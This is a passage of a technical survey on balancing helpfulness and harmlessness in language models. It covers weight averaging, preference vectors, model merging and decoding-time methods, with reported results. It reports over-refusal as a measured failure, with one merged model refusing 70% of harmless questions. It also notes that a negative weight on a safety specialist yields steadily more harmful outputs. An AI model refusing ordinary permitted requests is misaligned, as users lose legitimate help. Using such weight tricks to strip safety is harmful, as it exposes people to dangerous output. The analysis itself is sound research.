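Changing the weights during training helped much less when the objectives really conflicted. It gave only limited gains on Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where shorter responses were consistently less accurate. Lu and colleagues suggest that such models may lack the capacity to improve on every goal, or may have little room left to improve after pretraining. Reweighting can keep training from neglecting an objective that improves slowly, but it cannot create good compromise answers if the model being trained has none.

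## Averaging the weights of specialist policies

Weight interpolation lets a developer choose the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness after training. The averaged model is the same size as either specialist, so it takes no more compute to run.

It is surprising that averaging works at all. A network's answers depend on its parameters in a highly non-linear way, so a point halfway between two good models could easily be a bad one. Rame and colleagues, who call the averaged models rewarded soups, found that the average usually works if both specialists start from the same pretrained model. Their recipe has three steps:

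1. Take one pretrained, instruction-tuned model and fine-tune a separate copy on each reward, keeping all other settings the same. This gives parameters $\theta_{\text{help}}$ and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$.
2. For a coefficient $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, compute $\theta_\lambda = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{help}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{safe}}$.
3. Try several values of $\lambda$ on validation prompts and keep the one whose answers best fit the developer's preferences.

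Two training runs therefore give a curve of policies. Testing another value of $\lambda$ requires generating and scoring answers, but no more training.

### Two working hypotheses

Write $R_k(\theta)$ for the average score on goal $k$ of the model with parameters $\theta$. The first hypothesis is *linear mode connectivity*, which for two specialists means that

$$R_k(\theta_\lambda) \;\ge\; \lambda\,R_k(\theta_{\text{help}}) + (1-\lambda)\,R_k(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

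for both goals and every $\lambda$. The right-hand side is the score of a coin flip that picks the helpful specialist with probability $\lambda$. So the hypothesis is that a soup never does worse than the matching coin flip on either goal. This is almost the same as test (c) in the first section, except that it allows a tie.

The second hypothesis is that the soups cover the whole trade-off frontier. For every policy $\theta^*$ on the frontier, there is some $\lambda$ with

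$$R_k(\theta_\lambda) = R_k(\theta^*) \quad \text{for both goals}.$$

If the second hypothesis holds, some soup is optimal for any weighted sum of the two rewards, and training a separate model for each weighting wastes computation. This hypothesis is much stronger than the first because it compares soups with every model that the same training procedure could produce, not only with the two specialists. Nobody knows the true frontier of a real language model, so Rame and colleagues use multi-objective RLHF as a stand-in for it.

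### Rewards shaped like hills

Rame and colleagues prove that the hypotheses hold approximately in a simplified setting, where each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters and each specialist has reached the maximum of its own reward. In the simplest version,

$$R_k(\theta) = R_k(\theta_k) - \eta_k\,\lVert \theta - \theta_k \rVert^2.$$

Each specialist then sits at the top of a round hill, and $\eta_k$ measures how steep the hill is. The first hypothesis follows immediately, because a dome lies above any straight line drawn between two points on its surface. The second also holds. If the developer puts weight $w$ on helpfulness, the best possible model is a soup with

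$$\lambda = \frac{w\,\eta_{\text{help}}}{w\,\eta_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\,\eta_{\text{safe}}}.$$

Even here, the coefficient equals the preference weight only if the two hills are equally steep. If the harmlessness hill is twice as steep, the best coefficient for a helpfulness preference weight of 0.3 is about 0.18.

In a more realistic version, the steepness also varies between parameters. Each parameter then has its own ideal coefficient, but a soup has to use one coefficient for all of them. How much reward this loses depends on $M$, the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness for any single parameter. Suppose each specialist scores 1 on its own goal and 0 on the other, and the developer weights the goals equally. The even soup scores 0.75 on both goals, compared with an average of 0.5 for choosing a specialist by coin flip. By Rame and colleagues' bound, the best possible model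 averages at most 0.78 if $M$ is 2, but could average up to 0.92 if $M$ is 10. The guarantee therefore weakens as the two goals come to depend on different parameters.

A quadratic approximation is reasonable only near the point it is built around. The argument therefore holds only if the specialists' weights stay close together, which a shared starting model encourages but does not ensure.

### What the LLaMA-7B experiments tested

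Rame and colleagues tested soups on an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B. They trained the specialists with PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, and used low-rank adapters, which leave the original parameters fixed and train small added matrices.

On two summarisation tasks, one reward model scored completeness and the other scored faithfulness to the source. Results were compared using an inverted version of hypervolume, where lower is better. The soups scored 0.367 on Reuters news, about 8% worse than multi-objective RLHF at 0.340. On Reddit posts they scored 1.176 against 1.186, a 1% improvement small enough to be noise. The soups needed only two training runs. They also scored above the straight line between the specialists, as the first hypothesis predicts.

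The reward models were small networks, such as GPT-2 and DeBERTa, and much smaller than the language model they were used to train. But the same reward models also scored the results, so if the language model exploited their errors, the evaluation would count that as an improvement.

These experiments provide little evidence about helpfulness and harmlessness. One task uses prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, and its stated aim is to give helpful and harmless answers. However, its four reward models, all from the open-source chatbot project OpenAssistant, differ only in architecture and training, and all score answers on general adequacy. The answers were also only 16 to 32 tokens long, which leaves little room for a useful but safe explanation.

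Other experiments in the paper suggest that soups do worse when rewards conflict. In image captioning, soups outperformed multi-objective training most when the two metrics were similar. They did worse than multi-objective training when one of the metrics was METEOR, because training on METEOR lowered the other scores. In image generation, soups of two models trained for different aesthetic tastes beat multi-objective training. Results got worse when Rame and colleagues added a reward for whether images were "not safe for work", which was inversely correlated with image quality.

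Rame and colleagues acknowledge that soups are likely to do less well with fully antagonistic rewards, because the specialists may end up further apart and the steepness ratio $M$ may be larger. For such rewards, they suggest combining soups with multi-objective training. Helpfulness and harmlessness can be close to antagonistic, as Bai and colleagues' specialist reward models showed.

### Adding a helpful and a harmless vector

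Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, combined models trained on the real pair of goals. They fine-tuned four copies of the same model with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF. One copy learned from the helpfulness labels and another from the same labels reversed, so that it preferred the less helpful answer. The other two did the same with the harmlessness labels. A *preference vector* is the difference between the parameters of two opposite models:

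$$\phi_{\text{help}} = \theta_{\text{help}+} - \theta_{\text{help}-}, \qquad \phi_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{safe}+} - \theta_{\text{safe}-}.$$

The developer adds both vectors to the starting model:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{safe}}\,\phi_{\text{safe}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a scaling coefficient, not the steepness of a hill. The scaling coefficients need not add up to 1, unlike the coefficients in a soup. An even soup of two specialists adds half of each one's change to the starting model. Adding both changes in full moves the model twice as far in the same direction.

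Liang and colleagues varied the two coefficients from −1 to 1 on Llama-3.1-8B. Raising either one smoothly improved the corresponding objective, with little loss on the other. A finer grid from 0.5 to 1.5 showed mild trade-offs, and performance peaked near 1, which they used as the default. They describe how best to choose the coefficients as an open problem.

They attribute the weak conflict to the helpful and harmless vectors pointing in partly the same direction. The cosine similarity between the two was between 0.34 and 0.40 in the three models they tested, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in direction. Training for the two goals therefore changed the parameters in partly the same way. The data probably contributed to this. PKU-SafeRLHF labels the same pairs of answers for both goals, so both specialists learn the same preference whenever the two labels agree.

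The starting model was also well below the frontier. Adding both vectors to Llama-3.2-3B raised helpfulness from 0.25 to 1.39 and harmlessness from −2.27 to 3.59, but these gains provide little evidence about how sharply the goals conflict at the frontier.

Liang and colleagues also compared their method with a model made by averaging the weights of two PPO-trained specialists equally. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The scores come from reward and cost models, and the refusals are responses to ordinary factual questions.

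| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even soup, PPO | 1.81 | 5.57 | 19% |
| Preference vectors, DPO | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10% |
| Preference vectors, PPO | 2.47 | 5.93 | 70% |

The model with DPO preference vectors was more helpful but less harmless than the soup. Human raters agreed, and in their rankings it beat 78% of its competitors on helpfulness and 52% on harmlessness, compared with 38% and 59% for the soup. But the two models differ in both training algorithm and merging rule, so the comparison cannot show which rule is better.

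In the last row, both methods use PPO, and the preference vectors beat the soup on both scores. But the preference-vector model refused 70% of harmless questions, so it was hardly more helpful in the ordinary sense. Choosing coefficients by these scores alone would have selected the worst assistant in the table.

The reversed models seem to add something useful in an ablation on Llama-3.1-8B. The changes learned by the helpful and harmless models alone scored 1.45 and 1.27, compared with 2.00 and 3.25 for the full vectors. The helpful and unhelpful models' changes are not exact opposites (their cosine similarity is −0.71), and Liang and colleagues infer that each carries distinct information. But subtracting two nearly opposite vectors also produces a longer one. If the two changes were equally long, the full vector would be about 1.85 times as long as the helpful change alone. Part of the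 gain may therefore come from taking a bigger step, which a developer could also do by using a larger coefficient, with half the training runs.

The DPO vectors were almost identical across random seeds, with similarities above 0.99 on this model. With PPO, the similarity between seeds was only 0.26 for the helpful vector and 0.21 for the harmless one, although the four changes used to compute these vectors were each fairly consistent, at 0.87 to 0.93. The opposite PPO runs must therefore have moved largely in the same direction, so subtracting one from the other removed the shared part and left mostly noise. Liang and colleagues think the variability comes from PPO's sensitivity to noise in the rewards. If so, the variability would probably be worse with weak reward models.

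### Merging models or mixing data

A developer with separate helpfulness and harmlessness data could also pool the data and train a single policy, which is close to the joint teacher in test (b). Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared pooling data with merging models on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They sorted ten preference datasets into five groups by the goals their labels covered, and trained one model on each group with DPO. They merged the five models in thirteen ways and compared the results with models trained on pooled data, which they selected or weighted in three ways.

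The table shows selected results for two students, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The overall gain is the average relative improvement on the three goals.

| Student and method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, starting model | 58.8 | 59.1 | – |
| Llama, best data mixture | 60.4 | 73.2 | 10.2% |
| Llama, rewarded soup | 59.9 | 70.5 | 9.6% |
| Llama, TSVM | 59.3 | 78.6 | 13.0% |
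| Llama, RESM | 59.6 | 79.6 | 15.0% |
| Mistral, starting model | 41.7 | 76.4 | – |
| Mistral, best data mixture | 42.5 | 78.6 | 1.5% |
| Mistral, rewarded soup | 42.2 | 77.0 | −0.2% |
| Mistral, TSVM | 43.0 | 80.9 | 2.5% |
| Mistral, RESM | 43.2 | 82.3 | 3.4% |

For both students, the best data mixture beat the rewarded soup on helpfulness and on harmlessness. On Llama, the soup did no better overall than one of the five models averaged to make it, which was trained on data labelled for both helpfulness and harmlessness and gained 9.7%.

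TSVM and RESM merge the models less crudely, by treating each specialist's change to a layer as a matrix and using singular value decomposition to split it into separate directions, ordered by strength. TSVM keeps the strongest directions and makes those from different specialists as close to perpendicular as it can, so that they interfere less when added. RESM, which Yang and colleagues developed, also gives more weight to specialists with unusually large changes in a layer and varies the number of directions it keeps.

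Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is better than mixing data, but only two of the thirteen merging methods, TSVM and RESM, beat the best mixture on both students. Merging also had more chances to produce a high score by luck, because they tried thirteen merging methods and only three mixtures.

The harmlessness scores are misleading too. They average SaladBench, which tests safety, and OR-Bench, which tests whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. On Llama, RESM raised the OR-Bench score from 27 to 69 but lowered SaladBench from 91.2 to 89.9. All of its gain in "harmlessness" therefore came from refusing fewer harmless requests, which many people would count as helpfulness. The data mixture reached only 50 on OR-Bench but raised SaladBench to 92.1. On Mistral, RESM beat the mixture on both tests, so its advantage is more convincing there.

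GPT-4 Turbo supplied the preference labels in most of these datasets, so the teachers were stronger than the students, the opposite of weak supervision. Some teachers also gave labels that covered two goals at once. A test with weak specialists could give better or worse results.

### Why averaging can fail

The method depends on a shared starting model because many sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour. For example, swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections leaves a network's output unchanged. Two networks trained from scratch will usually arrange their neurons differently, so averaging them blends neurons with unrelated functions. Rame and colleagues note that linear mode connectivity fails for such networks, and that realigning the neurons first has had only moderate success. Long fine-tuning could also move the specialists' weights too far apart to average well,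 but soups still worked when the researchers doubled the training time on news summaries and captions.

Extrapolating far beyond the specialists is riskier. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried a coefficient of 5 on a helpful policy and −4 on a harmless one to see whether they could make the model harmful. These coefficients add up to 1, but they put the merged model four times as far beyond the helpful specialist as the two specialists are from each other. In their example, the merged model just repeated the same word.

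Even between the specialists, a coefficient of 0.3 may not correspond to a preference of 0.3. The two can match, though, as in the earlier example, where a full answer scores (1, 0), a partial answer (0.6, 0.6) and a refusal (0, 1). If training can change only the three answers' *logits*, the numbers the model converts into probabilities, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the helpful specialist's logits are 10, 6 and 0, and the harmless specialist's are 0, 6 and 10. Their average is 5, 6 and 5, which gives the partial answer a probability of 58%, the same as training on the equally weighted sum.

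In this model, interpolation works perfectly and the coefficient equals the preference weight. But suppose the developer trains the harmless specialist less strongly, at $\beta = 0.2$, so that its logits are 0, 3 and 5. With a coefficient of 0.3 on the helpful specialist, the soup's logits are 3, 3.9 and 3.5. A weight of 0.46 on helpfulness would produce the same logits, because the more strongly trained specialist contributes more to the average.

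Rame and colleagues found that in captioning, setting the coefficient equal to the preference weight was close to optimal. Shi and colleagues warn that the relation between the two is generally complicated, and that setting them equal can produce a worse policy. A developer can instead choose the coefficient using validation prompts, but this requires a judge more reliable than the weak teachers.

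Sometimes no coefficient is right. Shi and colleagues prove that for the KL penalty, and for most of the alternatives to it, there are cases where

$$\theta^*_w \notin \Big\{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i \,:\, \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \lambda_i = 1\Big\},$$

where $\theta^*_w$ is the optimal policy for the weighted objective and each $\theta_i$ is an optimal specialist. In other words, the best compromise is not any average of the specialists. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it says nothing about how often such cases occur in practice.

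They give an intuition based on attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on the others. An attention layer multiplies its input by a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$, and then compares the results. Reversing the signs of both matrices changes nothing, because the two minus signs cancel. But if a share $\lambda$ of the average comes from a copy with reversed signs, the query matrix becomes

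$$(1-\lambda)\,W_Q + \lambda\,(-W_Q) = (1-2\lambda)\,W_Q,$$

and the key matrix shrinks by the same factor. The attention scores are therefore multiplied by $(1-2\lambda)^2$. At $\lambda = 0.3$, they fall to 16% of their original size. At $\lambda = 0.5$, they are all zero, and the layer attends equally to every token it can see. Two models that behave identically have produced an average that behaves quite differently.

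Fine-tuning from a shared model is unlikely to reverse the signs of whole matrices, because the parameters would have to move a long way. The example therefore helps explain why soups have no general guarantee, but it is less useful for predicting when they will fail.

Shi and colleagues also explain that averaging is safe when the specialists differ only in a final linear layer, because averaging their parameters is then the same as averaging their logits, as in the three-answer example. A developer can average the logits directly even when the specialists differ in other layers too, but then has to run both models. In Rame and colleagues' captioning experiments, combining the models' predictions scored better than averaging their parameters but took twice as much computation to run.

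## Combining specialists at each token

Multi-objective decoding (MOD) combines the specialists' predictions at each token without changing their parameters. Shi and colleagues proposed it as an alternative to weight interpolation. The specialists must share a token vocabulary but can differ in architecture and size, and a developer can change how much each one counts from one prompt to the next.

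### From added rewards to multiplied probabilities

MOD recovers each specialist's reward in the same way as DPO. If a specialist $\pi_i$ is optimal for a reward $r_i$, then

$$r_i(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z_i(x).$$

The developer therefore no longer needs the reward models. Putting the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i r_i$ into the formula for the optimal policy gives the best policy for that sum:

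$$\pi_w(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\prod_i\left(\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{w_i} = \prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}.$$

The reference model cancels because the weights add up to 1. The weighted sum of rewards becomes a weighted product of policies, which is the same as a weighted sum of their logits. In the earlier example, where a partial answer scores 0.6 on both goals, training on the weighted sum of rewards would give exactly this combined policy.

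A randomised mixture averages the probabilities instead of multiplying them, which can give very different results. Suppose the helpful specialist answers the lock request with full instructions 90% of the time, the outline 9% and a refusal 1%, while the harmless specialist refuses 90% of the time, gives the outline 9% and gives full instructions 1%. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives the outline 9% of the time. The product gives it 32% of the time and each of the other answers 34%, because multiplying greatly reduces the probability of any answer that either specialist rarely gives.

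As in a soup, a specialist trained with a smaller $\beta$ counts for more than its weight suggests.

### Whole responses and single tokens

The product applies to whole responses, and nobody can compute it for every possible response. Shi and colleagues therefore approximate it by applying the product to one token at a time and using greedy search, which takes the highest-scoring token at each step.

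Combining the specialists token by token can shift the balance between the goals. In the lock example, suppose the instructions and the outline both begin with "Locks" and the refusal begins with "Sorry". The helpful specialist starts with "Locks" 99% of the time and the harmless one 10% of the time, so the equally weighted product starts with "Locks" 77% of the time. Over complete responses, this method produces the instructions 39% of the time, the outline 37% and the refusal 23%, whereas the exact product would give 34%, 32% and 34%. The difference arises because the helpful specialist mostly follows "Locks" with the instructions and the harmless one with the outline, but combining their first-token probabilities treats the shared first word as agreement. An exact method would have to account for every possible continuation before choosing the first token.

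Greedy search then picks the most likely option at each step, however small its lead. Here, at equal weights, it would choose "Locks" and then the instructions, which lead the outline by 51% to 49%, so the assistant would give full instructions every time.

Shi and colleagues justify searching for the single best response by proving that, among all responses whose weighted reward reaches some threshold, the one with the highest product is the most likely under the reference model. That is a sensible target, although the developer doesn't choose the threshold and a greedy search may miss the response. They acknowledge that decoding by token may degrade performance. Greedy search also leaves no distribution to sample from, so they could not measure the KL divergence from the reference model, and their comparisons with other methods don't control for it.

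### Why the penalty must not rule answers out

Recovering rewards from specialists works only with certain penalties. The slope of the KL penalty becomes infinite as an answer's probability approaches zero, so an optimal specialist gives some probability to every answer that the reference model could give. A penalty with such a slope is called a *barrier function*. Other barrier functions lead to other ways of combining the specialists. For example, reversing the direction of the KL divergence replaces the product with roughly a weighted harmonic mean, which gives even less weight to answers that have a low probability under one specialist.

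Shi and colleagues illustrate the need for a barrier with an example that has no penalty at all. Answer A scores 1 on the first goal and −1 on the second, and answer B scores the reverse. Of two other answers, C and D, one scores 0.5 on both goals and the other scores 0 on both. One specialist always gives A and the other always gives B, whichever of C and D is the good compromise, so no rule that uses only the specialists' probabilities can identify it. They also prove that with any non-barrier penalty, such as total variation or chi-squared, every method that combines only the policies, including MOD and weight interpolation, can fall short of the best policy by an arbitrarily large reward.

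A very weak KL penalty has nearly the same effect in practice. With $\beta = 0.01$ and the partial answer at (0.6, 0.6), the helpful specialist would give the partial answer with a probability of about $4\times10^{-18}$. The formula uses this probability, but it is too small to estimate from samples in any training run. Stopping training early avoids such extreme probabilities, but the specialists are then no longer optimal.

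### Helpful, harmless and humorous specialists

In the test closest to this subject, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF and used PPO to train specialists for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The helpfulness and harmlessness reward models were GPT-2 large networks, so this is another case of weaker, much smaller models being used to train stronger ones. The same reward models scored the results.

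MOD clearly beat weight interpolation on every pair of goals, and scored 12.8% higher overall when all three goals were weighted equally. It fell behind multi-objective RLHF when balancing harmlessness with humour.

That percentage comes from average scores of 0.44 and 0.39. It depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point, and adding 1 to every score would reduce it to under 4%. MOD had the higher weighted score in seven of ten weightings. Weight interpolation scored higher in the other three, all of which put a weight of at least 0.4 on helpfulness.

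The table gives the equally weighted results and a calculated row for choosing one of the three specialists at random, with probabilities of 27%, 40% and 33%.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful specialist | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmless specialist | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humour specialist | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Weight interpolation | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
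| MOD | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Random choice | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

The harmless and humour specialists each have a higher average than the equal mixture. More seriously, the random choice almost exactly matches MOD on all three goals. At weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, MOD scores 0.23, 0.48 and 0.32, and a random choice with probabilities of 35%, 51% and 14% scores 0.23, 0.49 and 0.39. MOD does better than a random choice at most of the other weightings, but usually only slightly. Weight interpolation has a lower average than MOD at equal weights, but it exceeds what a random choice could reach there by slightly more than MOD does.

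So these results give only weak evidence that combining the specialists' predictions finds better compromises than a random choice, although MOD is more consistent.

In a second test, Shi and colleagues used DPO on BeaverTails comparisons to train one specialist on labels for the "better" answer and another on labels for the "safer" answer, with Alpaca-7B as the reference model. On 200 prompts, MOD generally beat weight interpolation under four penalties. It was slightly worse than MODPO, a version of DPO that trains a new policy for each weighting by adding one specialist's implied reward to the loss for the other goal's labels. MOD's approximations or imperfections in the specialists probably explain the gap, which was small compared with the saving in training.

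### Specialists of different sizes

Shi and colleagues also combined three Tulu 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters and two with 13 billion. Weight interpolation cannot combine models of different sizes. CodeTulu-7B specialises in programming, Tulu-HH-13B was trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and Tulu-Ultra-13B was trained on general quality feedback. The table gives percentage scores on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, reasoning tasks), GSM (school mathematics problems), and tests of coding and toxicity. Lower toxicity is better, and the weights are in the order code, HH, Ultra.

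| Model or weights | BBH | GSM | Coding | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTulu-7B | 49.1 | 33.0 | 41.7 | 5.0 |
| Tulu-HH-13B | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 0 |
| Tulu-Ultra-13B | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 35.4 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 0.58 |

The mixture with the most weight on code beats all three models on coding and BBH, but it doesn't beat the best of them on GSM or toxicity. Its largest reported improvement, 33.3% on GSM, is relative to the coding model, the weakest of the three at mathematics. The equally weighted mixture is worse at coding than any of the three models.

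The gains on BBH are interesting because randomly choosing among the models could not produce them. But the derivation assumed that all specialists started from the same reference model, and these specialists did not. The product then corresponds to a penalty for moving away from a blend of their starting models, which may help or hurt depending on the task. The objectives here are also mostly different skills, which conflict less than helpfulness and harmlessness do.

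The formula also allows negative weights, as long as the total is still 1. Shi and colleagues found that a negative weight on the safety specialist made MOD's responses steadily more harmful, whereas a soup broke down. A specialist trained to avoid harm therefore also contains the information needed to produce harmful responses, so developers should protect its weights as carefully as those of a model with dangerous abilities.

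### When the specialists are imperfect

Real specialists only approximate the optimum, and weak teachers make the approximation worse. Shi and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Let $p_i$ be the ideal specialist for reward $r_i$ and $\pi_i$ the actual one. Then

$$V^* - V \;\le\; 2\exp(C)\,\mathcal{L}.$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the largest difference between $\log p_i(y\mid x)$ and $\log\pi_i(y\mid x)$ across all specialists, prompts and responses. $C$ is an upper limit on the KL divergence of the reference model from each specialist, actual or ideal. The left-hand side is the KL divergence between the actual mixture and the ideal one. This divergence times $\beta$ equals the shortfall in penalised reward, so the bound does not directly limit the loss of raw reward.

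If $C = 2$ and $\mathcal{L} = 0.1$, the bound is about 1.5. The factor $\exp(C)$ is unnecessary when the weights are positive. If every specialist's log-probabilities are within $\mathcal{L}$ of the ideal ones, their weighted average is within $\mathcal{L}$ of the ideal weighted average. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 adds at most another $\mathcal{L}$ to the difference. The mixture's log-probabilities are therefore within $2\mathcal{L}$ of the ideal mixture's, and the KL divergence is at most $2\mathcal{L}$.

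Mixing therefore cannot greatly amplify the specialists' errors. But even the tighter bound guarantees very little for weak specialists, because $\mathcal{L}$ is measured on the worst response and adds up over its whole length. An error of 0.05 per token, always in the same direction, reaches 10 after 200 tokens. A reward model's mistake can lead to an equally large error. If a harmlessness reward model scores one rare kind of dangerous answer 1 point too high, a specialist trained perfectly on that reward at $\beta = 0.1$ gives that answer a log-probability about 10 too high. The bound also covers only the exact product over whole responses, so it doesn't include the additional errors from token-by-token search.

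Shi and colleagues tested imperfect specialists by stopping training early on three Mistral-7B models, which specialised in helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. A reward model scored the results on five aspects of quality. Equally weighted MOD had a higher average score than weight interpolation under all four penalties. It beat the best single specialist under only two of them, by about 0.6 and 0.9 points on scores near 59, and lost under the other two by 1.2 and 0.5. Mixing was therefore fairly robust to early stopping, but no more reliable than picking the best specialist.

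For weak specialists and a strong student, they suggest a variation that nobody has to train the large model for:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{large}}(y\mid x)\prod_i\left(\frac{\pi_i^{\text{small}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\text{small}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{w_i}.$$

Each fraction measures how much fine-tuning changed a small model's probabilities, and the formula applies the same changes to the large model. This extends *proxy-tuning*, an existing method for a single objective. Shi and colleagues give the multi-objective formula but do not test it. The formula would work well only if the changes that suit the small model also suit the large one, whose most probable answer may be quite different.

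### Reward models that steer decoding

Developers can also skip the specialist policies and let reward models steer a language model directly. Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, treat writing as a search. At each step, the language model proposes its most likely next tokens and extends each one a little way, so that the reward model has more text to score. The search then takes the token with the highest value of

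$$\log P(\text{text so far}) + \lambda\, h(\text{text so far and its extension}),$$

where $h$ is the reward score and $\lambda$ sets its influence.

They trained three reward models from OPT-125M, one on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, one on the harmless part and one on all of it. They used these to steer MPT-7B-Instruct, which is more than fifty times as large. Because the specialists and the joint model share an architecture and data source, this is a rare direct test, with weak teachers, of comparison (b) from the first section. Human annotators judged the responses. The HarmfulQ column uses only malicious questions, and the other two use the separate harmlessness and helpfulness test sets of HH-RLHF.

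| Reward used in decoding | HarmfulQ: harmless | HH-RLHF: harmless | HH-RLHF: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| Harmless specialist | 100% | 57% | 23% |
| 0.75 harmless, 0.25 helpful | 100% | 57% | 34% |
| 0.50 harmless, 0.50 helpful | 77% | 57% | 48% |
| 0.25 harmless, 0.50 helpful | 43% | 40% | 67% |
| Helpful specialist | 20% | 37% | 77% |
| Joint model | 100% | 67% | 67% |

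The equal mixture does much better than randomly choosing one specialist for each prompt. Choosing the helpful specialist for 46% of prompts would match the mixture's helpfulness of 48%, but the responses would be harmless only 63% and 48% of the time on the other two tests. However, the joint model dominates all three mixtures.

This is surprising at first, because Tanwar and Atanasova found the largest interference in joint reward models of about this size. One explanation, suggested by their XSTest results, is that the joint model had learned something about when to refuse and the specialists had not. The specialists' scores may also be in different units, and the three mixtures may have missed a better weighting.

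The test apparently used only 30 prompts, since most of the percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 30. At that size, a single percentage has a standard error of up to 9 points, and the joint model's 10-point lead on HH-RLHF harmlessness would be a difference of only three responses. Its leads of 23 and 19 points over the equal mixture are harder to attribute to chance.

Huang and colleagues also compared decoding with RLHF, using the joint reward model for both and the smaller Dolly-v2-3B as the language model. RLHF was harmless on 80% of malicious questions and helpful on 70% of ordinary prompts. Decoding alone reached 83% and 53%, and the two together reached 93% and 70%, so decoding can supplement RLHF training rather than replace it. In another test, the prompt contained a safety instruction, but added text that pushed the model to start complying left only 20% of responses harmless.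 Steering with the harmless specialist raised this to 73%.

### Protecting the worst score

Fixed weights may suit one prompt and not another. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, adjust the weights as the response develops, to protect whichever goal is doing worst. Their method, RMOD, solves

$$\max_\pi\,\min_w\;\lambda\sum_i w_i V_i(\pi) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

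where $V_i$ is the expected final score on goal $i$ if the reference model writes the rest of the response. A separate *value function*, trained on complete responses and their reward scores, estimates each $V_i$. The method works on blocks of text:

1. Sample several possible next blocks from the reference model, usually 16 blocks of 16 tokens.
2. Estimate every block's value on each goal.
3. Find the weights that make the best attainable result as low as possible.
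4. Keep the block with the highest value under those weights, and repeat.

Suppose three blocks have helpfulness and harmlessness values of (3, 0.5), (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 2). With equal weights, the method chooses the first block. With a large $\lambda$, the worst-case weight on helpfulness lies between 0.25 and 0.4, and the method chooses the second, balanced block. With a small $\lambda$, the weights stay nearly equal.

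The weakness of this approach is that helpfulness and harmlessness values need comparable zero points, which a plain weighted sum doesn't require. If every helpfulness value were 2 points higher, RMOD would treat harmlessness as the neglected goal and switch to the third block.

Son and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B-it with helpfulness and harmlessness scores on HH-RLHF prompts. RMOD had a higher worst-case reward than every other method, including equal weights, weight interpolation and MOD. But the value functions were trained using the same reward models that scored the results.

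GPT-4o, a more independent judge, scored harmlessness and helpfulness separately, and a response won if its lower score beat the lower score of the reference model's response. RMOD won 59.1% of comparisons and equal weights won 57.6%. If this test used the same 1,024 prompts as the others, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the benefit of adjusting the weights is uncertain. Policies trained on both rewards with equal weights did worse, winning 54.6% with GRPO and 52.8% with DPO.

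On another dataset with five goals, equal weights improved the other scores but reduced safety, while RMOD maintained it. RMOD still outperformed equal weights with up to ten goals, but the worst-case scores of both fell.

### A safety limit for a frozen model

A cost limit avoids the need to compare zero points across goals, since only harm needs a meaningful zero. *Safe RLHF* adjusts its penalty rate for harm throughout training. LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, finds a single rate in advance and leaves the model unchanged. For a cost limit $d$, it chooses the non-negative $\lambda$ that minimises

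$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right] + \lambda d.$$

The developer samples several responses to each of a small set of prompts, scores them, and estimates this expression for different values of $\lambda$. The optimal policy's expected cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a binary search finds the right value. In the lock example, the search would give the same rate of 1.26 as the constrained training, but would calculate it directly from the reference model's probabilities.

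The score $r - \lambda c$ can then guide any decoding method. The safety calculation is exact for the ideal policy over whole responses, which *best-of-N* approximates by sampling $N$ complete responses and keeping the highest-scoring one. For methods that choose token by token, the calibrated $\lambda$ is only a sensible starting point.

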